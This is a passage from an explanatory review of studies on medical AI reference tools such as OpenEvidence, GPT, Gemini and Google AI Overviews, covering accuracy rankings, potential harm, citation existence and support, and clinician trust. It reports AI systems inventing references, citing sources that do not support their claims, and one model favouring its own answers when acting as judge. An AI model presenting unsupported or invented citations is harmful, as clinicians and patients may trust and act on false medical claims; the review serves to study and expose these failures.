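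Answer length explains part of the ranking. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. But Claude and Gemini gave answers about as long as OpenEvidence's, so length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over them.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured potential harm with 1,100 tasks based on cases that primary care doctors refer to specialists for advice. Experts made 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible management options. On this measure, the clinical tools did better than the general models. However, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes an automated way to measure harm, cites NOHARM as finding potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases across 20 language models and four clinical tools.

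| Questions | Judges | Better rated |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA and HealthBench (*Nature Medicine*) | three AI models | general models |
| 100 from physicians, collected from a hospital's ChatGPT | 12 physicians at one institution | general models |
| 620 from users of OpenEvidence | 149 physicians in 36 states | OpenEvidence |
| 187 from HealthBench (Feng and colleagues) | the same physicians | OpenEvidence |
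| 1,100 specialist consultation tasks (NOHARM) | experts' ratings of each option | clinical tools |

When tested on physicians' own questions, each kind of system did better on those from its own users. Doctors may take different kinds of questions to each tool. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but asks a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A test made up of lookups would therefore suit OpenEvidence, while a test of complicated cases would suit a general model.

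The choice of questions can't explain why the two studies' HealthBench results disagreed, because both used the same benchmark. AI judging alone is probably not the reason either. When Feng and colleagues had models repeat the physicians' task, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, but the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. The studies also used different versions of the systems, and one scored each answer separately while the other compared answers in pairs.

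None of these tests shows how much the medical literature contributed. The general models in the test by Feng and colleagues could search the web, so the test compared two kinds of retrieval, with different models and instructions on each side. A direct test would run OpenEvidence's model on the same questions with search turned off, or with Wikipedia in place of its collection. MedQA is also a poor test of a reference tool, because its four-option exam questions are unlike the questions doctors look up.

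The quality of the answers may also depend on where the user works. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in countries including Kenya, Oman, Taiwan and Uruguay searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate. Answers to searches from the United States agreed better with management guidelines, as one might expect, since the collection began with US government publications. The clinicians who rated the searches also wrote the study, and they made only 80 evaluations.

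### Does the cited source exist?

*When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests asking of a citation whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation and what they intend to do. For example, a trial in adults may exist and support a dose but be the wrong basis for treating a child.

The clinical tools have their clearest advantage in citing references that exist. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts and did not confirm any as invented. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared OpenEvidence with four general chatbots on surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Two studies examined newer versions of ChatGPT: *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy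 of ChatGPT-5*, on orthopaedic recommendations, and *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*.

| Tool | Subject | References | Invented or impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | five specialties | 4,979 | none confirmed |
| OpenEvidence | hypospadias | 47 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | hypospadias | 40 | 0%, but 85% mentioned guidelines only in general terms |
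| ChatGPT-4o | hypospadias | 33 | 15% |
| Zhipu Qingyan | hypospadias | 17 | 24% |
| DeepSeek | hypospadias | 39 | 33% |
| ChatGPT-5 | orthopaedics | 2,736 | 7% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | open fractures | 45 | 33% |

The higher rate for ChatGPT-5.3 doesn't show that the newer version was worse, because the subjects differed and its 45 references included repeats. Even real references often contained mistakes. Only 49% of ChatGPT-5's had no error in the title, authors, page numbers or other elements. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which covered neurological intensive care, found that 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok were invented. Many of these had plausible authors and journal titles, so a reader couldn't tell they were invented without searching for the paper.

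A tool can avoid inventing references by copying them from the documents it retrieves, while a chatbot that writes them from memory may make them up. Retrieval doesn't remove this risk if the model can still add references from memory. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, given real references in its prompt, added untraceable ones.

### Does the source support the claim?

Lotan and colleagues checked whether OpenEvidence's references existed, not whether they supported its statements. Studies of other systems found far more unsupported statements than nonexistent references. The best-known method for checking support is SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to compare each medical statement with the web pages cited for it. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), at least half of the responses contained a statement that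 the sources did not support.

The results are similar for Google's AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used a trained classifier to compare 12,175 cited statements with their sources, and it rated 47.1% as supported. The classifier was stricter than human readers, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% interval 45% to 69%). Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

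Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, tested references that GPT-4o and GPT-5 supplied for their answers to 40 medical questions. In the three citation styles common in medicine, 61% to 83% of the references matched a paper in PubMed. The researchers then used a small model trained for the purpose to compare each claim with the title and abstract of the matching paper. In standard citation styles, it found no support for 45% to 53% of GPT-5's claims and 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o.

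For comparison, the researchers in the same study ran their checker on about 57,000 cited statements in clinical guidelines written by people. It found support for only 54%, close to the result for GPT-5's matched references. One likely reason is that the checker reads only abstracts, while the supporting detail is often in the full paper. The checker also flagged about 5% of the guideline statements as contradicting their source, and two annotators confirmed 32 of the 100 flagged cases they reviewed. If that proportion holds for the rest, around 1.5% of the guideline statements contradict the paper they cite, and a tool that repeats the guidelines accurately will repeat those errors.

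### A supported answer may still be wrong

An answer can be wrong even if its source supports it, for example when it accurately repeats an outdated abstract, and a correct answer can cite an irrelevant page. Agnoli and colleagues measured both support and correctness in the same answers, using GPT-4.1 to grade the Overviews against the physicians' criteria. They found almost no correlation (0.01) between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without sources scored 40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2% for those with sources.

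Gemini may have answered mainly from its parameters and attached sources afterwards. Or the pages may have been so outdated or unreliable that agreeing with them didn't make an answer more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no answers from Gemini without retrieval. Either way, readers couldn't use the citations to identify the more accurate Overviews.

Most of the accuracy points the Overviews lost were for omissions, not false statements. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had described a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22% of the Overviews made such a claim. The Overviews most often lacked sources on high-risk questions, citing none for 17.6% of them, compared with 6.4% of low-risk questions.

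### Can a doctor check the answer in time?

OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 references per prompt in the audit by Lotan and colleagues. A doctor who spent one minute on each would need more than half an hour. By comparison, physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and judge them on five criteria.

*Verifiable by Construction* tests a possible solution: requiring the model to attach a short, exact quote to each claim so that the reader doesn't have to open the source. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 222 questions from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They gave fourteen models the same guideline sections and had another model judge whether the quotes supported every detail of a claim. The table shows results for eight of the models, as percentages of all their claims.

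| Model | Has an exact quote | Quotes support the whole claim | Full support found in the quotes or elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
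| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most of the models could copy text accurately but often quoted too little of it. For example, a claim might give a drug, a dose and an age limit while the quote mentions only the drug. Claude Opus 5 scored low even though the guideline sections fully supported 85% of its claims. For more than half of those claims, the reader would have had to look beyond the quote to find the full support.

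Even with the better results, a doctor would still have to check many answers against the guideline. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer. If each claim had an independent 75.6% chance of being fully supported by its quotes, a doctor could check only about half of the answers completely without opening the guideline. The conditions were also favourable, because the test used four guidelines and the questions were written to be answerable from them.

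### Effects on clinicians and patients

NOHARM includes a randomized study of 101 US generalist physicians. Physicians with AI help gave better recommendations than those using conventional resources, but they often left out valuable recommendations the AI had made and scored lower than many of the AI systems alone. The study compared AI help as a whole with conventional resources, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieved text. OpenEvidence (2026) publicised that physicians in the study chose its tool more often than all other chatbots combined, which is evidence of popularity and may have little to do with accuracy.

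The NOHARM physicians worked on test cases, not with their own patients. The *JAMA* study covered real use on a huge scale, but it didn't measure whether the answers were correct or changed anyone's care. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman thinks this may be the wrong standard for a reference work, since few people expect one to affect outcomes by itself. His point is weaker for a tool that recommends treatment for a particular patient, because doctors may follow such advice more directly than they would a textbook chapter.

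There is better evidence that citations affect trust. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Most people probably don't check. Agnoli and colleagues cite a study by the US-based Pew Research Center, which found from browsing records that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared.

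In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, primary care physicians also found references reassuring. They described checking the reliability and methods of cited sources, which gave them a sense of security. This check can catch an unreliable source, but it may not reveal when a reliable source doesn't support the claim, which the audits suggest is a common problem.

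*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a randomized study in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations much more when these were divided into separate claims, each linked to a guideline, than when they came with traditional kinds of explanation. Higher trust is a benefit only if the claims are correct, so such studies should also measure how often clinicians reject a false claim that comes with a convincing link.

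### Rules about sources

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from US medical device regulation. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on them. The Act doesn't specify how closely a source must support a claim or how long the review may take. A list of 33 real papers gives clinicians sources to check, but hardly any could check them all during an appointment. The exemption doesn't cover tools that advise patients.

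Voluntary standards for health websites are more specific, but they apply to the page, not the answer. The *JAMA* criteria cover whether a page lists its authors, sources and dates and discloses who paid for it. HONcode, a code for certifying health websites, also covers whether the page supports the patient's relationship with a doctor instead of replacing it. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a page met these standards and the accuracy and completeness of an Overview that cited it (−0.05 for the *JAMA* criteria and 0.10 for HONcode).
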